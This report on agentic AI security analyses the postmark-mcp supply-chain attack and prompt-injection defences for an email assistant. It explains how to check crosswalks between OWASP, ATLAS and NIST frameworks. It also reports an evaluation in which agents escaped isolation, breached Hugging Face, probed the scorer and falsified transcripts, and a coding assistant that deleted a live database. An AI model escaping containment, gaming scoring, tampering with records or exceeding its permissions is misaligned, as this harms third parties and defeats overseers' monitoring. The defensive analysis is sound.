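Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In 2025 someone used npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, to publish postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

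Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own tool on npm. A developer looking there for the official version could easily have installed the fake.

The malicious version came out on 17 September 2025, and npm users had downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before its removal, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. That figure assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation. Koi also sells protection against such packages, which is another reason to treat its estimate with some caution.

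None of the six prompt-injection patterns would have helped. Even if the mail assistant committed to writing to John Doe before reading anything untrusted, the tool would still add its own hidden recipient when it sent the message. CaMeL's interpreter would check the address before calling the tool, so it would find nothing wrong. The tool would return only a confirmation to the model that the email had been sent.

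A tool registry like the one in SP-047 is more useful here. A company that had approved version 1.0.15 and blocked automatic updates would have kept the clean version until someone reviewed the next one. None of the tests that SP-047 lists for a new tool would reveal an extra copy, but the reviewer could find it by comparing the code of the two versions, or by sending a test message and checking who received it.

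The component that enforces a restriction also matters. If the company lets its assistant write only to colleagues but relies on the email tool to enforce this, a malicious tool can ignore the rule. The mail service will reject the copy to the outside address if it enforces the rule itself.

Some companies wait before installing new versions of software. A one-day wait would have avoided an attack in March 2026, when attackers put compromised versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent libraries use to connect to models, on Python's public package index. The compromised versions were available for three hours and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. One day would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, because OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record, appeared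 nine days after the malicious release. Longer waits avoid more attacks but also delay security fixes.

The OWASP category is ASI04, and Koi notes that OWASP's exploit tracker cites the package under that category. AML.T0086 in ATLAS fits closely because it explicitly covers malicious tools. Under Map in the AI RMF, the company using the tool should have listed it among the agent's components. Koi says such tools often appear in no inventory. But an assessment of any of the first 15 versions would have found the tool harmless, so the company would also have needed to review each update, which belongs under Manage.

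### Hugging Face: agents that broke out of a test

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in isolated environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents then began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

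About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. No outsider had told the agents to attack anyone. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

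The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The patterns against prompt injection are designed to protect a well-meaning agent from misleading outside text, but in this incident the model in charge caused the problem itself. Under plan-then-execute, the model could have included cheating in its plan, and the software would have carried it out. An action-selector would have limited the damage by offering only harmless actions, but a test of hacking ability needs open-ended tools.

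One part of the incident does resemble prompt injection. OpenAI says that messages from other agents caused some models to deviate from their goals. Keeping those messages away from models that could take actions might have slowed the spread, but it would not have stopped the agents that started the message board.

That leaves isolation, monitoring and governance. OpenAI already had isolation broadly like SP-047's, with separate containers and restricted network access, but the agents had permission to use a shared service, which was the weak point. OpenAI is now adding independent layers of protection so that one flaw no longer opens a route to the internet. Many workloads also shared one credential for the service, whereas SP-047 requires each agent to have its own identity. Separate identities would have made misuse easier to trace and stop, but would not have removed the flaws.

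### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the breach:

- In late May, agents in training runs reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
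- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was. Under the AI RMF, this was mainly a failure of the Manage function, because the responders could have stopped the evaluation in June but judged it unnecessary. The Govern function also applies, because an organisation must decide in advance who should be told about such an alert and when to stop a test. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

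OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI tested this after it knew what to look for, so the monitoring may work less well on unfamiliar misbehaviour.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Agents still had a reason to tamper with the evidence, which supports NIST's advice to keep logs where an agent cannot alter them.

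The natural OWASP category is ASI10, rogue agents. ATLAS fits only partly. Hugging Face faced a recognisable attacker that used stolen credentials, but MITRE's older ATT&CK is a better fit for attacks on ordinary servers. OpenAI faced a threat from its own AI system, while ATLAS mostly records attacks *on* AI systems.

### The answers side by side

| | EchoLeak | postmark-mcp | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
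| Source of the harm | An outsider's email | A tool's code | The agents' own behaviour |
| Best pattern or control | Code-then-execute with data tracking | Tool registry with fixed versions | Layered isolation, monitoring and a kill switch |
| Would any of the six patterns help? | Yes, some | No | Only by removing the tools the test needed |
| OWASP category | ASI01 | ASI04 | ASI10 |
| ATLAS techniques | Mostly fit | Fit closely | Fit partly |
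| AI RMF function | Measure | Map, then Manage | Manage and Govern |

OWASP's list has a suitable category for all three incidents, but the first two are weak tests of it. They happened before OWASP published the list in December 2025, and its contributors knew about EchoLeak. The Hugging Face breach came seven months later, so it is better evidence that the categories can describe new failures. OpenAI would still have needed other guidance to work out how to contain its agents.

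Help Net Security reports a related OWASP argument that AI safety and AI security teams should not be separate when agents act on live data. OWASP's example is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but one could have exploited the same permissions. The Hugging Face breach supports the argument as it applies to permissions and isolation, which limit an agent whatever the reason for its behaviour. The argument does not extend to most of the prompt-injection patterns.

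### What the incident record leaves out

In June 2026, OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* found that prompt injection bears on six of OWASP's ten agentic categories. This count of categories doesn't show what share of failures involved injection, although Help Net Security's headline about the finding said that injection drives "most" security failures of agents. Because injection bears on so many categories, a good defence against it can reduce several kinds of risk at once.

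Prompt injection kept first place on OWASP's list for language model applications despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says that OWASP analysed 7,714 incidents and that the top risk "almost didn't make it".

Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so an employee might have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, would have been even harder to spot. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data could leave without a trace in the victim's own security logs, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains.

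Published incidents are also a selected sample. Security companies found both EchoLeak and postmark-mcp, and such discoveries help them attract customers. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. METR says it knew its investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

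Incident counts also depend on what people include. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes an OWASP incident report that features a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break in. The breach matters to anyone defending a government network, but it is little help in designing a secure agent.

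A pattern's successes are even less visible. If a mail assistant reads a malicious invitation and nothing happens, nobody publishes an incident report. Companies could record each tool call their software blocks, but this would undercount the successes of plan-then-execute. Once the plan is fixed, the model cannot request a forbidden call, so there is nothing to block or record.

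## How are frameworks mapped onto each other, and how far can the mappings be trusted?

The postmark-mcp attack falls under ASI04 in OWASP's agentic list and fits the technique AML.T0086 in MITRE ATLAS. A crosswalk is a table that lists matches like this for every item in two documents. It can save a company work. If the company's auditors already check AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST SP 800-53, the crosswalk should show which OWASP risks that check helps with. But many crosswalks only pair items up, without explaining what the pairing means.

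### What a crosswalk claims

In February 2024, NIST set out its method for mapping documents in IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024). The report uses the term "concept crosswalk" for a table that records only that two items are related. In its example, a table links one standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's AC-2, account management, without showing whether the two are equivalent, one helps achieve the other, or they just overlap. An auditor would treat these cases very differently.

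A bare crosswalk is enough to point readers to more information. For more demanding uses, Scarfone and colleagues want the mapper to state who will use the table and why, which kinds of item it compares, the direction of the comparison, and how complete the table is. They also advise recording only the strongest direct links, because a table full of weak ones loses its value.

They offer several styles that carry more information. A structural mapping records only how one document is organised, for example that AC-6(7) belongs under AC-6. A supportive mapping records how one item helps achieve another, and the mapper can specify the kind of help:

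- "Example of" means that the first item is one way to achieve the second. A dual LLM design is one way to segment an agent, which ATLAS recommends as AML.M0032.
- "Integral to" means that the second item is impossible without the first, which is part of it. Revoking an agent's credentials is integral to retiring the agent.
- "Precedes" means that the first item is a prerequisite. A company has to give each agent its own identity before it can block one agent without blocking the others.

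A supportive mapping can also mark two items as contrary, such as a rule to keep all the assistant's mail for a year and a rule to delete each message once the assistant has answered it.

### Five relations between sets

The set theory style treats each item as a set of requirements and compares the sets for two items. NIST allows five relations between them. The controls in these examples are invented for the mail assistant.

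| Relation of A to B | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A person approves every email to an outsider | No email leaves the company until a person approves it |
| Subset of | The platform logs every email the assistant sends | The platform logs every tool call |
| Superset of | When an agent retires, the team revokes its credentials and its tool access | When an agent retires, the team revokes its credentials |
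| Intersects with | A person approves every email to an outsider | A person approves every email with an attachment |
| No relationship | A person approves every email to an outsider | The platform pauses an agent that exceeds its token budget |

The mapper also has to choose whether to compare the wording of two items, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. This choice can change the mapping. For example, two NIST frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

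These relations work best between documents of the same kind, such as two control catalogues. They fit the documents about agents less well, because OWASP's categories are harms, ATLAS's techniques are attacks and NIST's controls are safeguards. Least privilege, for example, is neither a subset nor a superset of goal hijacking. A team needs to record that one mitigates the other, and by how much, but NIST's ready-made relations do not include "mitigates". Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. Their method gives no way to map a technology's components to the threats and countermeasures in NIST's catalogues, and they suggest that mappers with unusual needs define a custom style.

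### Why links do not chain

If one table links OWASP's risks to ATLAS and another links ATLAS to NIST's controls, a spreadsheet can join them into a table from OWASP to NIST in seconds, but some of the resulting links will be false.

Suppose the assistant sends four emails. The first two go to outsiders, the last two go to colleagues, and only the second and third have attachments. Three controls each cover some of them:

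```
A = emails to outsiders       = {1, 2}
B = emails with attachments   = {2, 3}
C = emails to colleagues      = {3, 4}

A ∩ B = {2}     B ∩ C = {3}     A ∩ C = ∅
```

A overlaps B, and B overlaps C, but A and C have nothing in common. A company that concluded from the two overlaps that its rule for outsiders also covers internal mail would be wrong about every internal message. Other combinations of links are safer:

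| First link | Second link | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | B equals C | A equals C, if both links compare the same thing |
| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B intersects with C | A and C have something in common |
| A is a subset of B | B is a superset of C | Nothing |
| A intersects with B | B intersects with C | Nothing |

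The fourth row causes trouble in practice because broad items have many links. A limit on who can receive the assistant's email and a limit on which folders the assistant can read both come under AC-6, but neither can replace the other.

The same thing can happen with the documents about agents. The postmark-mcp attack connects ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities, with AML.T0086, theft through an agent's tool. AC-6 is a natural safeguard against AML.T0086, and the company might apply it by letting the assistant email only colleagues. Joining the two links suggests that this restriction also deals with ASI04, but it works only when an agent misuses a legitimate tool. A malicious tool like postmark-mcp can ignore the restriction, and the company would not learn from the joined table that the mail service should enforce it instead.

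In NIST's guidance, Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming, when chaining mappings, that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. Software can convert most set relations into supportive ones, but an expert has to re-examine any pair labelled "intersects with", because that label records that two items overlap but not how.

A chain can still save time when searching. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, compare NIST's Cybersecurity Framework with SP 800-171, a set of NIST security requirements. Requirement 3.4.1 in SP 800-171 links to the control CM-8, an inventory of system components, and CM-8 links to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can start with those four instead of searching the whole framework. Keller and colleagues say that inferred links like these are neither verified nor authoritative.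 Even when both links are "equal", an organisation that implements one item does not necessarily comply with the other.

### The tables and tools in use

OLIR is NIST's public catalogue of mappings. Every entry compares a NIST publication, called the focal document, with another document. The catalogue records the versions of the mapping and the focal document, the intended audience and a contact. Drafts go through a 30-day public comment period. Mappers can also rate the strength of a link, but NIST prescribes no method, so two mappers' scores may not be comparable.

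NIST checks that each submission to the catalogue follows the format, but including a mapping does not mean that NIST agrees with it. When an outsider maps a document that NIST does not own, NIST does not validate the links. Keller and colleagues advise readers to prefer mappings that NIST has agreed to and mappings made by the owner of the other document. These are sensible rules of thumb, although an owner may want its document to look comprehensive.

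The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's machine-readable format for control catalogues. A third-party copy of its schema, lmodel's *Enum*, lists NIST's five set relations and "equivalent-to" as the permitted relations for mappings. Software can therefore find every control that only intersects with a requirement and send it to a person for review. Converting a mapping to OSCAL does not make its links more accurate.

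The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of more than 1,500 controls mapped to over 200 laws and frameworks, also uses NIST's set relations. Its guide, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, lets mappers assign a strength to each link.

In OpenCRE, an OWASP project, volunteers write common requirements and link sections of many standards to each one. A developer who looks up a requirement sees the linked sections side by side. OpenCRE can also compare two standards by following the paths between them, which is another form of chaining. As of 6 November 2026, its links did not record how strong each match was, according to *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026), though the comparison tool ranks the paths by a computed score.

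For agents, the broadest table is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's documents. If every vulnerability has an entry for every framework, there are 1,275 entries to keep up to date, and ATLAS alone changes every month. An April copy of the project's documentation, pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk*, shows how quickly such a table can become outdated. It used version 4.0.3 of OWASP's verification standard for applications, although version 5.0.0 had been out since May 2025, and the 2025 list for language model applications, which OWASP replaced in August 2026. A company should check which editions its copy covers.

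The new edition of that list has its own mappings, which OWASP says now extend to NIST, ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses.

OWASP has also published a narrower crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", as an example of an AIUC-1 requirement. It notes that both AIUC-1 and the AI RMF leave the means of enforcement to the company. A link from tool misuse to B006 would therefore show the company what an auditor wants to see, but not which component should stop the assistant from sending the invoices.

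The AIUC-1 crosswalk works in both directions, so a user can start from either document. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) also includes a gap analysis of eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, containing an agent while it runs, and evidence about where its components came from. This may be the most useful part, because companies certified under AIUC-1 can see where they might still be exposed, which they couldn't learn from a list of matches alone.

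### One model instead of many tables

Making a table for every pair of documents soon becomes impractical, because n documents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 31 documents, that means 465 tables. If each document links to one common model, 31 tables are enough.

In November 2026, the security consultant Pedro Farinha published AppSec Core, a model of this kind for software engineering. Farinha built it after trying to compare a security manual with each outside source in turn and finding that every source divided the work differently. The model has 259 elements in ten domains. Its 75 objectives are conditions that must be true of the software or the process that builds it. Each objective links to practices that achieve it and mechanisms that put it in place. The model also covers the evidence a team should keep.

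Suppose the company wants to add a new email package to its assistant. The model's supply chain domain includes objectives for keeping an inventory of such packages, assessing their risk and using only approved sources. NIST's CM-8 maps to the inventory objective, and SR-3, a supply chain control, maps to the approved-sources objective. The team can work from one set of objectives and still show an auditor which NIST controls those objectives correspond to.

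Farinha does not intend these links as a crosswalk between the sources. Two items linked to the same objective may cover different parts of it, so using the model that way brings back the chaining problem.

The main test was whether the model could cover the requirements in 31 sources. Farinha mapped 20 technical sources row by row, and 75.7% of the relevant rows fitted an element of the model. The rest, such as rules about staff or buildings, fell outside its scope. The sources led to five new objectives but no new domain, which suggests the basic structure is sound for ordinary software engineering.

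The evidence is much weaker for the documents that matter most for agents. Farinha used text similarity, much as a vector database does, to match 404 items from ATLAS, the AI RMF, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and two OWASP lists to the model. This linked 66.1% of the items, short of the 70% target Farinha had set beforehand. Several language models then reviewed the remaining 137 items. Farinha corrected their results and concluded that all 137 could fit into the model's existing elements.

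### How many of the links are right?

Farinha also checked 30 links of each type and found that 63% of those made by text similarity were wrong, compared with 17% of those Farinha had curated. The samples are small, so the true error rate for the curated links could plausibly be from about 7% to 34%. But the gap between the two methods is large, which is a good reason to distrust a crosswalk that software has produced by matching words.

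Errors also compound along a chain. If 17% of links are wrong and the errors are independent, both links in a two-step chain are right only about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83). This figure doesn't account for chains like the one from outsiders to colleagues, where both links are right but the conclusion is false.

An earlier test shows how easily a mapping can look better than it is. Farinha reported that the similarity links agreed with outside references for 100% of items in one comparison and 97.46% in another. The test counted two items as agreeing if they had any links in the same domain. Each item's links covered about half of the ten domains, so almost any two items passed. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, the scores were 98.2% and 97.3%. Farinha has withdrawn the original figures as evidence.

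The curated links did better in a stricter test. NIST's guidance on secure software development includes its own references to other standards, and Farinha checked whether both ends of each reference had the same main objective in AppSec Core. They did in 42.8% of 138 pairs, compared with 8.7% of shuffled pairs. If secondary objectives count too, the figures are 70.3% and 21.2%. The links match clearly better than chance, but Farinha had used an earlier run of this test to correct some of them, so the test is not fully independent.

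One person wrote the manual, the model and the mappings, and no outside expert has reviewed them. Farinha also reports that a code generator passed more security tests when given requirements based on the manual and the model. On one benchmark, its pass rate rose from 77.4% to 93.0%. This is encouraging for the requirements, but it does not test whether their links to other documents are correct.

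### When the labels are wrong

SP-047, the pattern for companies that run many agents, has its own small crosswalk, in which Aurelius and Vitruvius link its safeguards to NIST controls and to OWASP's agentic Top 10. Several of the OWASP references do not match the published list in release 2.0, which they updated on 9 March 2026 and which was still on the site in May.

| Label in SP-047 | What the official number means | Closest official category to SP-047's label |
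|---|---|---|
| ASI-04 Cascading Hallucination | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | ASI08 Cascading Failures |
| ASI-09 Excessive Agent Autonomy | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None, though OWASP's other list has "excessive agency" |
| ASI-10 Cross-Agent Trust Exploitation | Rogue Agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| ASI-11 Guardrail Bypass | No such number | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, in part |

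The labels may come from a draft or a different list. ASI-11 is the least harmful of these errors because anyone who looks it up will find no such entry. ASI-04 is worse because the number exists and refers to supply chain risk. SP-047 addresses "ASI-04" by checking each agent's output before the next agent uses it. A company that copied this mapping into a spreadsheet would record its supply chain risk as covered, but checking output would not reveal the blind copies that postmark-mcp sent. SP-047 also recommends pinning versions and scanning outside packages, which suit this risk much better, but it gives them no ASI number.

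The control totals don't agree either. A diagram gives 33 NIST controls in 14 families, while the list at the end has 35 controls in 12 families. The diagram is dated February, so it may be older than the list, but an auditor who relied on it would still start with the wrong number.

SP-047 also claims to address 463 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK. Its text does not discuss hundreds of techniques individually, so the number probably comes from counting every technique that a separate table links to the pattern's controls. If so, the figure mostly reflects how broad the controls are and is a poor guide to how many attacks the pattern stops.

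### Checking a crosswalk before relying on it

Five details make a crosswalk much easier to trust:

| Detail | What to look for | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The edition of both documents | A link points to an item that has a new number or meaning |
| Direction | Which item is supposed to help with the other | A team that logs emails claims to log every tool call |
| Type of relation | A defined term, such as "subset of" or "partly mitigates" | A team mistakes an overlap for full coverage |
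| Stated reason | A sentence explaining the link | A reader cannot tell a mistake from a judgement |
| Named maintainer | A person or group, and the date of the last check | Errors stay in the table because nobody has the job of fixing them |

A good entry for the mail assistant could be short: "AC-6 in SP 800-53 Revision 5 partly mitigates ASI02 in OWASP's December 2025 list, because an assistant that can write only to colleagues cannot send invoices to a stranger." The mitigation is partial because the assistant could still send the invoices to the wrong colleague. The entry would also name whoever last checked it.

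SP-047 would do fairly well on these checks. It names its authors, gives a release date and usually explains its links. Its verbs are vague, since "addressed" and "mitigated" could mean almost any amount of protection, but its explanations can help readers catch wrong labels. For example, it describes "ASI-04" as one agent's false output reaching the next, while OWASP uses that label for supply chain risks. A reader will notice the mismatch only after opening OWASP's list, so it is worth looking up a few entries in the original documents before relying on any crosswalk, starting with the risks that would do the company the most harm.

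## How can one organisation use these frameworks together?

A crosswalk can show which items in two documents are related, but not which document a company should start with or who should decide when two safeguards conflict. The easiest way to see how the frameworks fit together is to follow one agent from the first decision to daily use.

Suppose a company wants to give its sales staff an assistant that reads their incoming email and calendars and can send replies. Staff want it to arrange meetings, as in "reply with the times I'm free next week", and to answer questions. For the second, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to reply with whatever the sender wants to know, based on the user's recent emails.

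### From an owner to a signed decision

The company starts by naming the head of sales as the assistant's owner. She decides what the assistant may send on its own and has the authority to switch it off. The developers would be a poor choice because they would be judging their own work.

She then writes down the worst outcome she will accept, which is that an outsider learns when an employee is free. Confidential text from other emails or from calendar entries must not leave the company.

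Next, the team considers who might attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the employee using the assistant gains nothing by attacking it, because it has the same access as the employee. An outsider might want to steal information, send messages in the employee's name, or hide messages by having the assistant delete or move them. The company prevents the assistant from hiding messages this way by giving it no tool that can delete or move them.

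| Step | Framework | Decision for this assistant | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | AI RMF, Govern | The head of sales decides what it may send alone | Signed record |
| Set the limit | AI RMF, Map | Outsiders may learn free times, but no confidential text | The same record |
| Write the attack path | ATLAS | Hidden instruction in an email, then collection of confidential text, then theft through the reply (AML.T0086) | One test for each step |
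| Check other risks | OWASP agentic list | Malicious mail connector (ASI04), unsafe generated programs (ASI05), staff who trust bad drafts (ASI09) | A line on each of the ten categories |
| Choose a pattern | Pattern catalogue | Code-then-execute, with automatic replies only for meeting times | Diagram of which text reaches which model |
| Attach controls | SP 800-53 | AC-6: no deleting, forwarding or new messages. AC-4: only fixed wording and free times leave without review. CM-3: someone reviews every change to the prompt, model or connector | Settings and change records |
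| Test | AI RMF, Measure | 300 hostile emails against drafts, and an inspection of the automatic replies | Results and test emails |
| Accept and monitor | AI RMF, Manage | The owner accepts the remaining risk and sets a review date | Signed acceptance |

The order is not strict. If the team chooses the code-then-execute pattern, the assistant will run programs written by a model, so the team needs to return to OWASP's list and address ASI05.

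AC-4 (information flow) matters more here than AC-6 (least privilege). The assistant is allowed to reply to strangers, so least privilege alone cannot prevent it from sending them the wrong text.

### Plan-then-execute or code-then-execute?

When the assistant arranges a meeting, the person requesting it may be an attacker. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant would commit in advance to reading the message, reading the calendar and replying to the sender. Fixing the recipient doesn't help if the sender is the attacker. If one model sees both the message and the calendar, an instruction hidden in the message could make it copy an entry such as "Call with takeover lawyers" into the reply.

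Code-then-execute makes it easier to keep the two apart. The privileged model might write this program:

```
message = mail.read(chosen_message)
days = quarantined_model("Which days does this ask about?", message)
slots = calendar.free_times(days)
body = fill_template("I am free at these times:", slots)
mail.reply(message, body)
```

The quarantined model may return only dates in the next two weeks, and ordinary software rejects anything else. The `free_times` tool, which is also ordinary software, returns start and end times without meeting titles. The template's wording is fixed. A hostile sender can therefore influence which days the reply covers, but can't add any text to it.

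A team could get the same protection from plan-then-execute by building these restrictions into the tools. For an assistant that only arranges meetings, this would be simpler and probably better. The extra work of the chosen design makes sense here because staff will make more varied requests. "Reply to everyone who asked for a meeting this week", for example, needs a loop over an unknown number of messages.

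The interpreter can also apply one rule to every program the model writes. It sends a reply automatically only if the body consists of the template and free times. Any other reply becomes a draft, which the employee checks and sends.

Drafts are the weaker part of the design. When a reply draws on the employee's recent emails, a quarantined model has to read them alongside the sender's message, so a hidden instruction could still get confidential text into the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reviewer could miss data encoded in invisible characters, so the company's software strips these characters, along with links and images. The assistant also cannot search legal or personnel folders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop but can be much harder through a voice interface, so staff can send drafts only from a screen.

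### What 300 clean tests show

The company can test drafts by planting a unique code in some confidential emails. Testers send 300 hostile messages, ask the assistant to answer each one, and search the drafts for the code. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests turning the actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile into test objectives and acceptance criteria. Here the criterion is that no draft contains the code. A person should also read a sample, because a simple search would miss the code if the model spelled it backwards.

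Suppose none of the 300 attacks succeeds. If each attack has the same chance p of success and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Testers find the 95% upper bound by setting this to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the true success rate were 1%, a clean run would happen only about one time in 20, and at higher rates it would be rarer. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the success rate at which a clean run has that one-in-20 chance.

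If the true rate were at the 1% bound, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of getting confidential text into at least one draft. The true rate may be far lower, but the company would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

It is also hard to make the test emails independent. If testers make 300 emails by rewording ten attacks, they learn much less than they would from 300 independent ones. The bound also applies only to attacks like those they tried. An attacker who knows how the defence works may succeed far more often, as happened with Munirathinam's detector. If an attack succeeds and the team fixes the cause, the team needs 300 new emails for the next test, because the fix may work only against the email that exposed the problem.

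The company can make the structural claim that no incoming email can put a meeting title into an automatic reply. To check this, an engineer reads the code for the date check, `free_times` and the template, lists everything that can enter the body of the reply, and confirms that no other route leads to the send tool.

Testing still helps here. One leaked title would disprove the claim and point to a bug, whereas one leak in a draft would only raise the estimated rate. The claim doesn't cover a malicious mail connector, so the team also needs to review updates.

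### What the owner has to accept

The head of sales now has to accept the two remaining risks or ask for changes, and she can probably accept both. Anyone who writes to an employee can learn when that employee is free. An attacker can also forge the sender's address, so that the assistant sends those times to someone who never asked for them.

The more serious risk is that an employee sends a draft containing confidential text. The 300 trials give a likely upper bound on how often a hostile email produces such a draft, but they don't measure how often staff would miss the confidential text. The company could measure that by planting bad drafts addressed to a test account and counting how many of the drafts staff send. If staff miss most of them, she should narrow the set of emails the assistant can search.

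After launch, the team watches for rejected dates and blocked programs. It repeats the tests whenever the model changes, and the head of sales reviews the assistant's permissions every three months.

### Taking one framework away

Leaving out each framework in turn shows how much this assistant depends on it.

Without the AI RMF, the team could still build and test the same assistant, but nobody would have decided whether a 1% bound is good enough or who is responsible for switching the assistant off. A one-page company policy that settles both questions could fill this gap.

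Without OWASP's list, which includes an attack path that begins with a hostile email, the team might never look at the mail connector. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the four highest-scoring frameworks by life-cycle phase. OWASP's agentic work had the highest average for threats that arise in design, 2.054 out of 3, followed by ATLAS at 1.732. None of the four averaged more than 1.651 for threats in operation. Their scoring has the weaknesses described earlier, but it suggests that no list will replace the owner's monitoring.

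This team would lose the least by dropping ATLAS, because the attack has only three steps and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same threat in their case study of an email assistant. The team would still lose a ready-made set of labels to share with the company's security staff and a regular source of new techniques to test. ATLAS would be harder to do without for an agent with more tools, which would have more possible attack paths.

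Without a pattern catalogue, the team would probably add a filter and ask staff to approve replies. That version might also pass 300 tests, but the company couldn't claim that its design rules out any attack.

Without SP 800-53, the assistant would be just as secure on its first day, but a year later someone might have given it a forwarding tool without anyone checking whether the original limits still applied. A company that isn't required to use NIST's catalogue could write its own short checklist, although outside auditors would know it less well.

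### Conflicts between safeguards

Investigators want complete logs, because they may need to see the exact email that misled the assistant. But logged emails contain customers' personal data, and data minimisation means a company should keep no more of it than it needs.

*Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026) recommends both audit logs that nobody can alter or delete without detection and, when a person asks for their data to be erased, deletion of every copy. It makes an exception for data the company can't delete, provided the company tells the person.

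The sales assistant could log each program, tool call and recipient, along with the message's ID, but leave the message text in the mailbox. If an employee later deletes the message, the log still shows what the assistant did, but investigators lose the hidden instruction that caused it. The company might therefore keep copies of suspicious messages for 90 days. It has to choose that period itself, because a crosswalk between a logging control and a privacy control doesn't specify one.

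Human approval conflicts with speed in a similar way. If the sales team sends 400 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes 200 minutes of staff time a day. If 300 of them are automatic replies about meeting times and can skip approval, this falls to 50 minutes.

Huang warns that if the system automatically approves requests when their deadline passes, an attacker can flood the reviewers with requests and wait. Automatically refusing expired requests is safer, but the same flood would then block legitimate replies. The sales assistant partly avoids this by leaving each draft with the employee who asked for it, so there is no shared queue to flood.

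A mapper can label two controls as conflicting, but the owner has to decide which one takes priority. The owner should also record the reasons, or the next reviewer may see a missing log field as a mistake and put it back.

### AAGATE: one platform for the AI RMF

Some groups have tried to combine the frameworks so that each company doesn't have to, but this work is still at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes projects to develop and test a risk management framework for agents.

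Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, start from the AI RMF and its lack of technical instructions. They describe a platform for running agents and assign more specific guidance to three of the framework's functions:

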